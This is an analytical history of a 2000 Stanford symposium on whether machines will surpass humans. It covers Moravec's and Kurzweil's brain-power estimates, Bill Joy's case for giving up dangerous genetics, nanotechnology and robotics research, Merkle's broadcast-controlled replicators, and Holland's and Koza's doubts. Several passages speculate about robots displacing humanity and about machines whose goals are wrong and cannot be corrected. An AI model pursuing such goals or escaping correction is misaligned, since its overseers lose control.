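The Integrity Papers' listener wrote that robots were at 10 MIPS and had to reach "1000 or better to mimic organic capacities". This contradicts the transcript, where Moravec said that 1,000 MIPS had already arrived and was enough for a small fish. The 10 MIPS figure may come from a remark about commercial robots, since Moravec's writings give that figure for the best of them. The listener's threshold is too low for a human by a factor of 100,000.

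The computing power of Moravec's machines still had to grow by the same factor to reach human level. That takes 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years at 18 months each. The next table shows how the date of human-level computing power changes with the doubling time, starting from 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

| Doubling time | Moravec's estimate (100 million MIPS) | Kurzweil's estimate (20 billion MIPS) |
|---|---|---|
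| 12 months | 2017 | 2024 |
| 18 months | 2025 | 2036 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2049 |

These dates are for a machine that costs as much as a good desktop computer did in 2000. The price matters because, as Moravec pointed out, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available.

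Moravec admitted that going from the retina to the whole brain was a "risky extrapolation". The result changes if the two are compared by number of neurons instead of size. His 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS. Most cells in the retina just sense light, and leaving them out would narrow the gap between the two estimates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, an account of his changing forecasts, Moravec recalls that he first scaled by neuron count and got 10 trillion operations a second for the brain, a tenth of his later figure.

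Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue used the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, roughly a thirtieth of that estimate, to play about as well as Garry Kasparov. This would fit the estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction. If the brain's computing power were ten times his estimate, Kasparov would be using a three-hundredth of it, which is not obviously wrong either.

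### Why the two estimates differ

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, although both men assumed 100 billion neurons. Kurzweil counted 200 calculations a second on each of 1,000 connections, or 200,000 per neuron. Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. Moravec told the audience that Kurzweil got "a larger number" by working at the level of neurons, whereas he himself replaced groups of a few hundred neurons with the most efficient code that would do the same job.

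Moravec's method is reasonable for the retina, because engineers understand its job well enough to write a program that does it. Nobody in 2000 could write an efficient program to replace the parts of the brain that handle language or planning, so nobody knew whether the computation needed for those parts could be reduced as much. Moravec's estimate is for a machine that behaves as capably as a person, and he conceded that 1,000 instructions a second was probably not enough to simulate a real neuron. Uploading a particular person might require the details that his efficient code leaves out, so Kurzweil's figure is safer for that purpose.

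Kurzweil later moved towards Moravec's estimate. In a self-interview for the "About the Author" section of a later book, *How to Create a Mind*, he says that he had since derived about 10^14 calculations a second, Moravec's number, and used a range of up to 10^16 to be conservative.

The 200-fold disagreement affects the forecasts less than its size suggests. It amounts to fewer than eight doublings of computer power, which would take about eight years if power doubles every year and eleven or twelve if it doubles every 18 months. Changing the doubling time from one year to two delays Kurzweil's date by 24 years. The hardware dates are therefore more open to challenge on the growth rate than on the neuron count.

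### Slow minds and minds in rocks

According to Linksvayer, someone at the discussion asked Kurzweil and Moravec whether, if people in a hundred years knew how to create machine intelligence, it could run on the computers of 2000. Both seemed to answer that those computers had too little storage and speed. Linksvayer accepted the point about storage but could not see why an intelligent program would not just run very slowly on them.

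In his published figures, Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. His robots had only a few hundred megabytes. A 1,000-MIPS computer would need about 28 hours to produce one second of thought by Moravec's estimate, and more than seven months by Kurzweil's.

Even so, Linksvayer was right in principle. With enough storage, a slow computer can carry out the same steps as a fast one and get the same result. Speed matters for a robot that must stop before it hits a wall, and for programmers, who could hardly test or train a mind that took a day to respond. These problems would make it hard to develop a mind on slow machines, but the questioner had assumed that somebody already knew how to make one.

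Several speakers viewed the mind as a pattern, and the idea of a slow mind also follows from this view. If only the pattern counts, neither its speed nor its substance should matter. As Linksvayer remembered it, Moravec went further and suggested that consciousness might be an *interpretation* of a pattern. An observer who knew what to look for could then perhaps find conscious patterns in a rock (Linksvayer's example).

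A rock contains an enormous number of moving atoms, and someone free to decide what each movement stood for could match them to the steps of a thought. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the pattern view, because if it implies that minds are everywhere, it is no help in deciding whether a robot has one. A defender can reply that a real mind would have responded differently to a different question, and the atoms in the rock would not. Moravec seems to have been content with the stranger conclusion that minds are everywhere.

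Kurzweil was more cautious, saying in the *Information Technology Symposium* that there is no absolute, objective test for consciousness. Scientists can test for behaviour associated with consciousness, but only by first assuming that beings who behave that way are conscious. People make this assumption about each other but disagree about whether animals are conscious. He expected fiercer disagreement about machines, even though they would seem more human than animals do.

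The two men also answered the question in the symposium's title differently. Kurzweil did not expect intelligent machines to invade from "over the horizon", because he thought people would enhance their minds by merging with technology. A critical review of his book in The New York Review of Books quoted his line "We will be software, not hardware" and observed that humans and machines have no conflict in his vision because humans become machines.

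Moravec expected robots to replace humanity and was not much alarmed by it. In the December article, he wrote that robots could displace people from existence "rather quickly", but he regarded them as humanity's children and thought that people should give them every advantage and then bow out. He added that people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first by creating "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while.

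## Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, and the replies

Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts frightened Joy because he believed them. He thought the progress they predicted would soon let a small group, or one disturbed person, kill on a scale that only governments had managed before, and he wanted people to agree to give up the most dangerous research while they still could. Moravec's reply survives in the transcript of his talk. Only listeners' recollections remain of what Joy, Merkle and Kurzweil said to each other that afternoon, but Joy had just set out his case at length in *Wired*.

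### How Joy came to write his essay

Joy's essay was published at least two weeks before the symposium. On 17 March, the technology news site The Register (2000) called it a landmark and complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on a single quotation in it, from the Unabomber.

Joy dates his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil spoke at the same conference. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, the philosopher whose view of machine minds no one on Hofstadter's panel defended. Kurzweil came over, and he and Searle resumed an argument they had begun on stage. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Searle said this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was telling him they were close.

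Kurzweil gave Joy part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most describes two futures. In one, people hand over more and more decisions because machines make them better, until society is so complicated that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. The reader learns only on the next page that the author is Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

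Joy found similar material in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec compared humans with South America's marsupials, nearly all of which disappeared within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Governments could, however, tax the robots and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Joy took these passages to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose knowledge he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

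Until 1999, Joy had also expected Moore's law to end around 2010. That summer a physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical, and he concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years and produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. A millionfold increase from 1,000 MIPS gives a billion MIPS, which is ten times Moravec's estimate for a human brain but a twentieth of Kurzweil's. Joy thought that much power would be enough for what both men had in mind.

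### Why he feared these technologies more than nuclear weapons

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as "GNR" and compared them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the 20th century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes too. Using the new technologies might require only knowledge, which anyone can copy. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" (KMD). Governments had developed most of the old weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR for profit and, in his view, had no financial reason to publicise the dangers.

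Even if almost everyone is harmless, such a weapon is likely to be used if enough people can make it. Suppose *N* people can make one, and each independently has a probability *p* of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1 per cent a year with a thousand capable people and about 63 per cent with a million. The numbers are invented, and Joy offered no such formula, but his argument has this form.

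Joy's other reason was that germs and replicating machines, unlike bombs, can make more of themselves. He quoted Eric Drexler, founder of the Foresight Institute, on tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days, an outcome that nanotechnologists called "gray goo". Joy thought that researchers would probably learn to build assemblers, molecular machines able to make almost anything, within twenty years, and that a laboratory accident might then be enough to cause such a disaster.

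The day after the symposium, Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Event on April 1*, objected to Joy's grouping of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He had not heard Joy speak and was asking others what he had said. Finney thought nanotechnology was too distant and a robot takeover too hypothetical to frighten a modern audience. He thought only the genetic threat had any force, and that it was just an updated version of the old threat of biological weapons. He wrote that genetics had never required an expensive laboratory for people with the right knowledge, and that terrorists could already get anthrax.

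If Finney was right, the danger Joy described was not new, but that would not make it smaller. Finney's point is more useful as evidence about *p*. If capable people had existed for decades without causing a catastrophe, either very few of them wanted to or the work was harder than it looked. Joy could answer that the knowledge was about to become much easier to use.

### What relinquishment would involve

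In the essay, Joy considered two alternatives. People could leave Earth, but he asked who would take responsibility for the majority left behind, and suspected that the dangers would follow the emigrants. They could also build defences, such as the shield of nanomachines that Drexler had proposed as a kind of immune system for all life on the planet. Joy replied that nothing could prevent the shield from attacking the life it was supposed to protect, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He also doubted that shields against any of the three technologies could be ready in time.

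For Joy, the remaining option was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to give up developing biological weapons. Joy explained that such weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country was safer if it never created them. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed.

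This reasoning also explains how an agreement between governments and companies could stop a lone attacker who would never sign it. Someone working alone may be able to copy a dangerous technology but not invent it, so if no large laboratory invents it, the attacker has nothing to copy. Relinquishment therefore has a chance only where inventing the technology is much harder than copying it, and only if laboratories would not take the dangerous step anyway for other reasons.

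The second condition is the difficult one because the conventions banned weapons but left biologists free to study disease, while Joy wanted to give up some of the knowledge itself, in fields with obvious commercial uses. He admitted that checking compliance becomes harder the more the forbidden work resembles the permitted work. He proposed inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would get new legal protection for their secrets, and scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they would suffer for it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

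Joy did not list the research that would have to stop. He hoped that people would work this out after first agreeing on what they wanted as a species, which would be difficult. Without a list, nobody could estimate what people would lose through relinquishment or how much danger it would remove.

### His talk at Stanford

According to Linksvayer, Joy talked mainly about disease. He said that crazy or sick people would soon be able to engineer extremely virulent germs in their basements, that there were millions of such people, and that a few successes would doom everyone. He described the plagues of ancient Greece and the Middle Ages, when besiegers catapulted infected corpses over city walls and doctors could do nothing. He warned against the "democratization" of knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) and thought that people had not evolved far enough to be trusted with such biology. Finney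 quotes Ken Clements, who summed up the prediction as "a 21st century of man made pestilence".

The transcript of Moravec's talk at organism.earth confirms much of this. Moravec responds to the danger of individual terrorists and genetically engineered diseases, contrasts modern medicine with the time of the plagues, and credits Joy by name with pointing out that these technologies need no special materials and work on a small scale. He was answering Joy the same afternoon, so his remarks are better evidence than notes written days later. They also suggest that Joy began by calling his view a minority one.

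The Integrity Papers' listener instead remembered Joy worrying most about the "mindlessness" of machines that process huge amounts of information without any values to guide them, and about swarms of tiny replicators. Both themes are in Joy's essay, and he may well have raised all of these dangers in his talk. But Linksvayer, Clements and Moravec all responded to what he said about germs.

Linksvayer noted few details of Joy's remedies beyond arms-control treaties and the methods for verifying them. Joy also mentioned strict corporate liability once, as a way to deter companies from developing dangerous technologies. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If a firm worth $10 billion risks doing $10 trillion of damage, 99.9 per cent of the possible loss falls on other people. In a note to his essay,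 Joy had quoted an analysis which found that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, and he concluded that only government regulation was left. So he presumably meant liability as an addition to treaties, useful against smaller disasters.

Linksvayer believed, without being certain, that Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent, not counting other horrible outcomes. This range probably came from two estimates that Joy cites in his essay. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil thought humanity had a "better than even chance" of getting through. Joy adds, as Linksvayer remembered, that neither estimate includes the many horrid outcomes short of extinction.

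If so, nobody estimated the range as a whole. Joy, or Linksvayer in remembering him, combined a minimum given by Leslie with a maximum implied by Kurzweil's remark. A risk of 80 per cent would be consistent with Leslie's figure, and a risk of 5 per cent with Kurzweil's. Neither figure was calculated from data. Linksvayer had the impression that the other speakers also regarded extinction as a real possibility, but regretted not having asked them.

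Spike Jones, who sided with Merkle, thought that Joy did an admirable job before a hostile audience and would have persuaded more people if he had published the talk instead of the essay. Linksvayer agreed that many of Joy's concerns were valid but disliked the scaremongering and the many quotations from famous people, especially Einstein. Jeff Davis (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, wrote that the audience forgot the warning as soon as Joy finished, because it wanted to hear about wonderful technology, and that Joy then sulked, apart from one joke about operating systems. But the Integrity Papers' listener saw people crowd around Joy in the hallway for most of an hour afterwards.

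### Merkle and machines that wait for orders

Merkle wanted the research to go ahead quickly. He argued, in the paraphrase of a listener writing for The Integrity Papers, that it is a tough world and that if you do not develop the technology first, someone whose outlook you dislike may. He also promised a machine in every home that could make whatever the owner needed, like the replicator in *Star Trek*. The listener thought that such a machine would wreck the existing economy and that Merkle did not address this.

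Merkle's argument that others would get there first is strong against a country that gives up the technologies alone. Joy wanted a verified agreement under which nobody would develop them, so a defender of relinquishment can reply that Merkle assumed the agreement would fail. But Joy's favourite precedent was a unilateral decision, to which Merkle's argument does apply.

Merkle also had a technical answer to runaway replication, the "broadcast architecture". When he asked who had heard of it, hardly anyone raised a hand, and Linksvayer at first took it for some kind of computer network. As Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the only part that replicates is a "constructor", a tiny machine that can receive and carry out very simple instructions. Unlike living things and most earlier designs for self-replicating machines, it doesn't carry a complete set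 of plans for itself. A central computer stores the plans, works out each movement and broadcasts it to all the constructors at once, for instance as changes in pressure. The constructors build copies of themselves, or some other product if the operator sends different instructions, and they stop building when the broadcast stops.

Freitas and Merkle recall that in 1992 Merkle described such constructors as "gutless wonders", barely able to carry out an instruction to move an arm one nanometre to the left. They compare the arrangement to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, which make proteins as instructed. They call the design "inherently safe" because a constructor can do nothing by itself, which is especially clear when the computer is a large one under human control. They also recommend a "vitamin" design, in which the machines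 depend on a material that must be supplied to them. They argue that the two precautions together leave almost no chance of replication outside a highly artificial setting.

Linksvayer was not convinced, relying on what he called intuition. Molecular memory ought to be so cheap that leaving the plans out would save little, and a receiver might cost more than it saved. He thought it would be simpler and safer to build machines that did one task a set number of times and then "died". A machine that accepts broadcast instructions can also be given bad ones, since its receiver will have security bugs like any other software.

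Freitas and Merkle's book contains an answer to the point about cost, because the constructor also omits nearly all the machinery for decoding and interpreting plans. The security objection is more serious, as their own comparison with the cell illustrates. A virus multiplies by using a cell's ribosomes to carry out viral instructions. An attacker who took over a group of constructors would have to keep transmitting to them, so the damage might stay local, but "inherently safe" is too strong a description of a machine that anyone in control of the signal can direct.

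Linksvayer complained that Merkle never really addressed Joy's points and offered wisecracks instead, such as asking whether some dangerous nanomachines would use the broadcast architecture or some other architecture. Merkle's question implies that engineers can choose a design that does not run wild, which is a good answer to the laboratory accident in Joy's essay. But Joy spent most of his talk on deliberate attacks. An attacker would choose the other architecture, and an engineered germ already carries all its own instructions.

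### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Joy seems to have noticed the gap. He asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and Merkle "fudged" his reply. The Integrity Papers' listener considered this exchange the closest the two men came to settling anything. By then the audience was in a minor frenzy and sympathized with the technologists.

The case for relinquishment depends on whether a technology favours attackers or defenders. Spreading one that favours attackers makes everyone less safe, even when most users mean well, while stopping research on one that favours defenders leaves people exposed to whoever continues in secret. Joy had already argued in his essay that destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones, and that an attacker need not be suicidal, since a device could be made to affect only one region or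 one genetically distinct group.

Defence against anything that multiplies depends largely on speed. If replicators double every hour and defenders destroy a fraction *k* of them every hour, the number of replicators changes by a factor of 2(1 − *k*) an hour, so it falls only if *k* is more than a half. A single strike that destroys 99.9 per cent of them gains the defenders only about ten hours, because ten doublings make up the loss. Defenders who reliably destroy 60 per cent every hour will eventually win. A defence therefore has to be permanently in place or arrive while the replicators are still few.

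Moravec thought that such defences would develop by themselves. He told the audience that Alfred Nobel must have had the same worry about dynamite. Knowledge of how to make explosives now spreads through books, and anybody can build a fertiliser bomb, yet the result has been isolated incidents, and society has evolved ways to counter them. He compared these to biological immune systems. The first self-reproducing organisms surely had none, he said, but defences evolved after some organisms began using others as raw material. He said that the same thing happened in some computer simulations of evolution.

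He applied this to engineered disease. He said nobody really knew whether such germs would be easy to make, since nature has already tried almost everything. Germs tend to become milder in the long run because killing their hosts is a disadvantage to them, though he admitted that new ones could be incredibly virulent in the short run. Medicine also now had knowledge and treatments that did not exist at the time of the plagues. An engineered disease might do considerable damage, but he expected the world to mobilise a thousand times as many people against it as had created it. He added that nanotechnology could cancel out biotechnology, and robotics could evade both.

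The dynamite comparison is the weakest argument here because explosions do not replicate themselves, even though knowledge of explosives spreads. Joy's point about self-replication was that a germ keeps spreading after its maker has stopped. The immune-system argument is better. Joy's objection to Drexler's shield, that it might turn on its owners, does not refute this argument, because Moravec meant many separate responses by doctors, governments and companies rather than a single device. However, immune systems evolved through the deaths of organisms that lacked them. Evolution therefore guarantees at most that something survives, which does not address Joy's worry about whether people would.

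A thousandfold advantage in numbers also helps only if there is time to use it. Moravec told the audience that people would sort out some of their new possibilities by trial and error. People have dealt with most inventions this way, and it works as long as someone survives to learn from the errors. Joy had warned in his essay that if people do the right thing only after trying everything else, they might lose the chance to do it at all. No surviving account records anyone on the platform answering this warning.

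Moravec added that an engineered disease would most likely come from a well-funded military laboratory, at least at first. He meant this to ease fears of a lone madman. The point also supports Joy's case, because a military laboratory belongs to a government, which can sign treaties and admit inspectors.

### Whether anyone could stop the research

In his best argument against relinquishment, Moravec used Joy's premises to reach the opposite conclusion. Because these technologies needed no special materials and little space, he said, "the possibility of stopping them is essentially zero". He added that the incentive to continue was tremendous, since a company that made one process slightly better would grow at another's expense. He recalled the slogan "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate", which American manufacturers heard in the late 1980s, when Japanese industry was outdoing them.

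Joy faced a dilemma, because the easier a weapon is to make in a basement, the more reason there is to ban it and the harder the ban is to enforce. He proposed stopping the knowledge while only large organisations could produce it. Moravec's point about competition is a stronger objection to this than his point about scale. Companies would reach the dangerous knowledge through many small improvements, each profitable and harmless on its own, rather than in one deliberate leap that an inspector could forbid. Joy had described the process in nearly the same words, as a series of "small, individually sensible advances" that adds up to great power and great danger.

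Jones reached a similar view from experience. He thought Joy had strong arguments that needed answers, but he had learned from his own employer that people ignore philosophy when there is money to be made. Clements went further, arguing from control theory that anyone inside a system changing this fast will see what is coming far too late to act. His argument supports acting before the danger is clear at least as well as it supports giving up. Joy thought the last chance to take control was approaching quickly but had not yet passed, and neither he nor Clements could show when that point was.

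Late in the afternoon, according to a listener's account in The Integrity Papers, Kurzweil argued against Joy with a joke. He presented an invented press release in which Joy announced that he was stopping all software and hardware development because it might harm the world. Everyone laughed, including the listener, who thought Joy looked hurt. The joke makes a fair point about where to draw the line, since nearly everything Joy feared would need the faster computers that his industry built. But Joy had already raised the problem in *Wired*, where he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop working on more reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and that he could now imagine such a day.

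Less than half an hour later, shortly before the end, Kurzweil conceded that unrestrained development of absolutely everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise. The listener believed he meant it. By this account, Kurzweil did not mention what should be restrained or by whom, so his concession falls well short of relinquishment. Still, the most optimistic speaker of the day agreed with Joy that some research might need limits. Koza also took Joy's side to some extent, but Linksvayer does not record why.

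### Machines with goals of their own

Joy mainly feared what people would do with the new technologies. The basement germ-maker has a human motive, and treaties, inspections, oaths and liability are all ways of controlling people. Intelligent machines are a separate danger in his essay, though it seldom gives them motives. In the passage from Kaczynski, people drift into depending on machines, which do not seize power. In the passage from Moravec, robots displace people by outcompeting them in a market. But Joy expected that an intelligent robot, which he thought possible by 2030, would soon lead to a robot species able to make evolved copies of itself. He denied that such robots would be humanity's children in any sense, a comparison that both Moravec and Kelly favoured.

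At Stanford, Joy came closest to this subject in his remark about machines without values. The Integrity Papers' listener took him to mean that such machines would produce results their designers did not expect, as ordinary software already did. Joy also spoke last that day, so softly that the listener nearly missed it. He told the audience that they did not realise where all the qualities they had been discussing came from. The listener thought he meant qualities like sentience, drives and motivations, and that he was also warning about what might happen when very different kinds of systems interact.

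Moravec offered the only known design for a robot's motives: his third-generation robot would avoid upsetting people and take correction from its owner. This covers a household servant built to please, but not a machine clever enough to earn approval in ways its owner would dislike, or one that nobody can correct. None of the surviving accounts records a discussion of how to give such a machine the right goals, or of what people could do if it had the wrong ones. Hofstadter had not invited anyone to speak on the subject, and the audience was more interested in germs and nanomachines.

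### What Joy and Merkle said later

Joy kept campaigning after the essay, with at least one further article or public talk a week, according to Manifest Technology. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes an appearance later in 2000 in which he spoke through a taped interview that the audience could question by typing. He again asked for checks on dangerous technology, arguing that nobody would want everyone to have a nuclear weapon in the garage on a bad day. This time he also asked whether people wanted to make a robotic intelligence that exceeded them, and warned of life-forms not made of protein that would multiply and threaten the planet.

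A Foresight Institute news item is headlined "Bill Joy advocates common sense, not banning research". The institute chose that wording and promoted nanotechnology, so the headline is weak evidence that Joy had retreated from his position. He had also appealed to common sense in *Wired*, as the reason for limiting research. He and Kurzweil were still debating in December 2001, when they recorded the Hoover Institution programme *Future Shock* (2001), on whether to embrace such a future or try to stop it.

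Merkle still supported research. In their 2004 book, he and Freitas listed arguments against designing molecular assemblers, beginning with the claim that they are too dangerous, and then proposed a design with built-in broadcast control. They also doubted that American drug regulators would ever approve a non-biological medical device for general use if it could replicate or evolve inside a patient.

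Some nanotechnologists gave up the self-replicating assembler. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* argues that they had solid engineering reasons as well as safety reasons, since life has not always found the most efficient way to do things. The essay answers a cynic who thought the change was largely political and that people would still need self-replicating machines to defend against hostile ones.

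## Holland and Koza: faster computers are not enough

Holland and Koza both argued, in broad terms, that machines might still be far from human intelligence in 2100 even if the hardware forecasts were right, because somebody has to know what the faster computers should do. They were hard to dismiss as outsiders, since Holland had invented genetic algorithms and Koza had used his extension of them to re-create patented electronic circuits. This account of their Stanford remarks relies on listeners' notes and second-hand summaries, but Koza's numbers can be checked against his papers from the period.

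### Holland on forecasts without a theory

Holland spoke briefly and, according to The Integrity Papers, poked gentle fun at both extremes. He believed that machine intelligence would come, but not by 2100. He said that software had improved far more slowly than hardware, and that people understood intelligence too poorly to say what a program for it should contain. He also said that predictions thirty years ahead fail unless a strong theory supports them.

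Astronomers can predict the eclipses of 2100 because they have such a theory. Moore's law had held for about 35 years by the time of the symposium without one, so Holland's rule is too strict. But Moore's law only predicts progress in chips. Kurzweil and Moravec also had to get from computing power to intelligence, and for that step they had rough comparisons with brains and animals instead of a long record of measurements.

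The rule also counts against Holland's own forecast. If nobody understands intelligence well enough to predict that machines will have it by 2100, nobody can rule it out either. Holland himself was wary of such forecasts. In an essay for the collection *The Next Fifty Years*, he wrote that "prediction is fraught with hazard" where it involves complex adaptive systems, such as economies, whose many parts keep adjusting to one another.

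At Stanford, Holland compared machine intelligence with fusion power. As Linksvayer remembered it, he said that fusion could be a very good thing, but that five decades of work and billions of dollars had not got very far because the theory was not good enough. The comparison is apt in that the sun shows fusion is possible and the brain shows intelligence is, but neither shows us how to build it. It is less apt commercially, and Moravec's plan relied on that difference. A fusion reactor that produces less power than it uses is worth nothing to an electricity company, whereas a program that recognises speech fairly well already has buyers, who pay for the next version.

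Someone in the audience offered a better example for Holland's side. An engineer, possibly at Sandia, a US government laboratory, had built a robot that walked using only twelve transistors and analogue feedback, while researchers with powerful digital computers struggled to make their robots walk at all. Moravec seems to have replied that analogue parts are bulky and that tiny digital computers would probably be cheaper in the end, however complex they had to be. Linksvayer pointed out that nobody had those computers yet. The right idea had apparently let the engineer do without millions of instructions a second. If intelligence is like walking, the computers of 2000 may already have been fast enough for much of it, and researchers may have lacked only the right ideas.

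### One more line on a Go board

Holland's other example was the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a grid of 19 lines by 19. Each point is empty, black or white, so the number of raw arrangements, including some that the rules forbid, is 3^361, or about 10^172. A board with one more row and one more column has 400 points, which is 39 more. The number of arrangements therefore grows by a factor of

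3^39 ≈ 4 × 10^18.

A computer that examined every arrangement would have to be that many times faster to finish the larger board in the same time. That would take 62 doublings of speed, or about 93 years at 18 months each. Kurzweil, in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, counted about 32 doublings since the first operating computers. Adding one line to each side of the board would therefore require almost twice as many doublings as computers had achieved in their whole history. Even if speed doubled every year, as Kurzweil believed it now did, the computer would not be fast enough until 2062.

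The arithmetic is right, but it rules out only exhaustive search, which even the best chess computer did not rely on. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^43 possible positions. At 3 million MIPS, Deep Blue would have needed about 10^23 years to go through them, even at one instruction per position. It beat Kasparov by looking several moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions. That approach worked badly in Go, where a player has far more moves to choose from and it is much harder to tell who is ahead.

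People adapt easily to larger boards. Beginners often learn Go on a 9-by-9 board, and what they learn still helps them on the full board, which has more than 10^133 times as many arrangements. They therefore can't be playing by counting arrangements. The more useful lesson of Holland's example is that a program needed some of the judgement that players have, which nobody in 2000 knew how to write down. The example does not show that finding out how would take 93 years, or any other length of time.

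According to a report of Holland's talk, Go is about 10^30 times as large as chess. That figure is much too low, so it understates his case. In 2016 the computer scientist John Tromp calculated that the full 19 × 19 board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, some 10^127 times Shannon's figure for chess. A ratio of 10^30 would be about right for a board with 12 or 13 lines each way. Holland may have been comparing something else, or a listener may have written down the wrong exponent.

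### Evolution needs a way to keep score

A genetic algorithm begins with a population of random candidate solutions. The computer scores each one for fitness and picks parents for the next generation, favouring those with high scores. It makes offspring by joining part of one parent to part of another, adds a few random changes, and scores the new generation. After many generations the best candidates may be very good, though nobody has told the computer how a good solution should be structured. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, traces evolutionary search to Turing in 1948. Turing had not thought of using a population or recombining parents. Holland described a method that used both in a 1975 book.

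Somebody must still supply the fitness measure and the environment in which the candidates compete, and Holland said both are often unclear. An engineer who wants an electrical filter can list the frequencies it should let through and have the computer score each candidate against the list, but nobody can write a list like that for understanding a joke or being a good friend. Candidates also adapt only to what they meet in their environment. Animals evolved in the whole natural world, with survival and reproduction as the score. Nobody knew how much of a world a computer would have to simulate to reward general intelligence.

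Linksvayer recalled Kurzweil telling the audience that he was evolving programs that acted as stock traders, with the successful ones recombining. The *Information Technology Symposium* describes the same technique and reports that the surviving programs can outperform experienced human analysts. The programs compete on real market data for thousands of generations, which takes powerful computers weeks, and each program's score is the money it makes. A program evolved on past prices may have adapted to accidents of those years that will not recur, and Linksvayer noted that Kurzweil did not say whether his programs were making real trades.

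Opinions differed on how much genetic algorithms had achieved. In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, Toffoli (1999) wrote that they had played only a modest role as design tools, despite their seemingly obvious virtues. In *Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Algorithms*, a paper for a volume in Holland's honour, Koza (1999) used examples from design to argue that Holland had been right to expect applications to artificial intelligence. Koza's later advice on where the method works best agrees with Holland, since it includes problems that nobody knows how to program but whose objective is clear, and problems for which engineers have good simulators to measure performance.

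### Koza's evolved circuits

Koza used genetic programming to design circuits. Each candidate program was a set of steps for growing a circuit from a very simple one, often a single wire, by adding parts and connections. The computer simulated the finished circuit and scored its behaviour.

In one run, Koza looked for a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first, random generation had a single working part, a capacitor that drained away some of the unwanted signal. It was a poor filter, but it gave selection something to build on. The best circuit of the run was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a coil and a capacitor like the first one. The telephone engineer George Campbell had patented that design in 1917, and the evolved circuit would have infringed the patent.

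Koza liked patents as a test because they come from outside the field. His group called a result "human-competitive" if it met at least one of eight conditions, such as having been patented, matching a result accepted by a scientific journal, or doing well in a contest with human entrants. By 1999 the group claimed 14 such results. In *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming*, an article published a month or two after the symposium, Koza (2000) wrote that computers were at last producing serious programs when told what to do rather than how to do it.

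However, re-creating an invention is easier than inventing it. Campbell had to see that such a filter was worth having, whereas Koza's team could start from a precise description of what it should do. The group answered part of this objection in 2002, when a run of almost 29 days produced two new inventions, for which the group later received an American patent. In a comment on Koza's next book, reproduced in the Genetic Programming Bibliography, Holland called the research "a tour de force". He evidently accepted that evolution could design things, even though he doubted the forecasts.

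### The brain second

Despite these successes, Koza did not side with the optimists. He was struck by how much computing the successes had required. According to Linksvayer, who admitted to being fuzzy on the details, Koza had tried many times to evolve a program for some tiny piece of human intelligence or perception, perhaps equal to one second of brain activity. Each attempt took about 10^15 operations, or months on a standard PC. Koza called this amount a "brain second" and considered it a huge barrier to machine intelligence.

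Koza's own equipment was much faster than a PC. His company, Genetic Programming Inc., ran a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II processors that needed two 25-ton air conditioners. The table uses the speeds Koza later published for his group's machines and counts each processor cycle as one operation, which is only roughly true.

| Computer | Years of use | Cycles per day | Time for one brain second |
|---|---|---|---|
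| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 2.16 × 10^12 | 463 days |
| Transtech, 64 processors | 1994–1997 | 2 × 10^13 | 50 days |
| Parsytec, 64 processors | 1995–2000 | 4.4 × 10^14 | 2.3 days |
| Alpha, 70 processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 7.5 hours |
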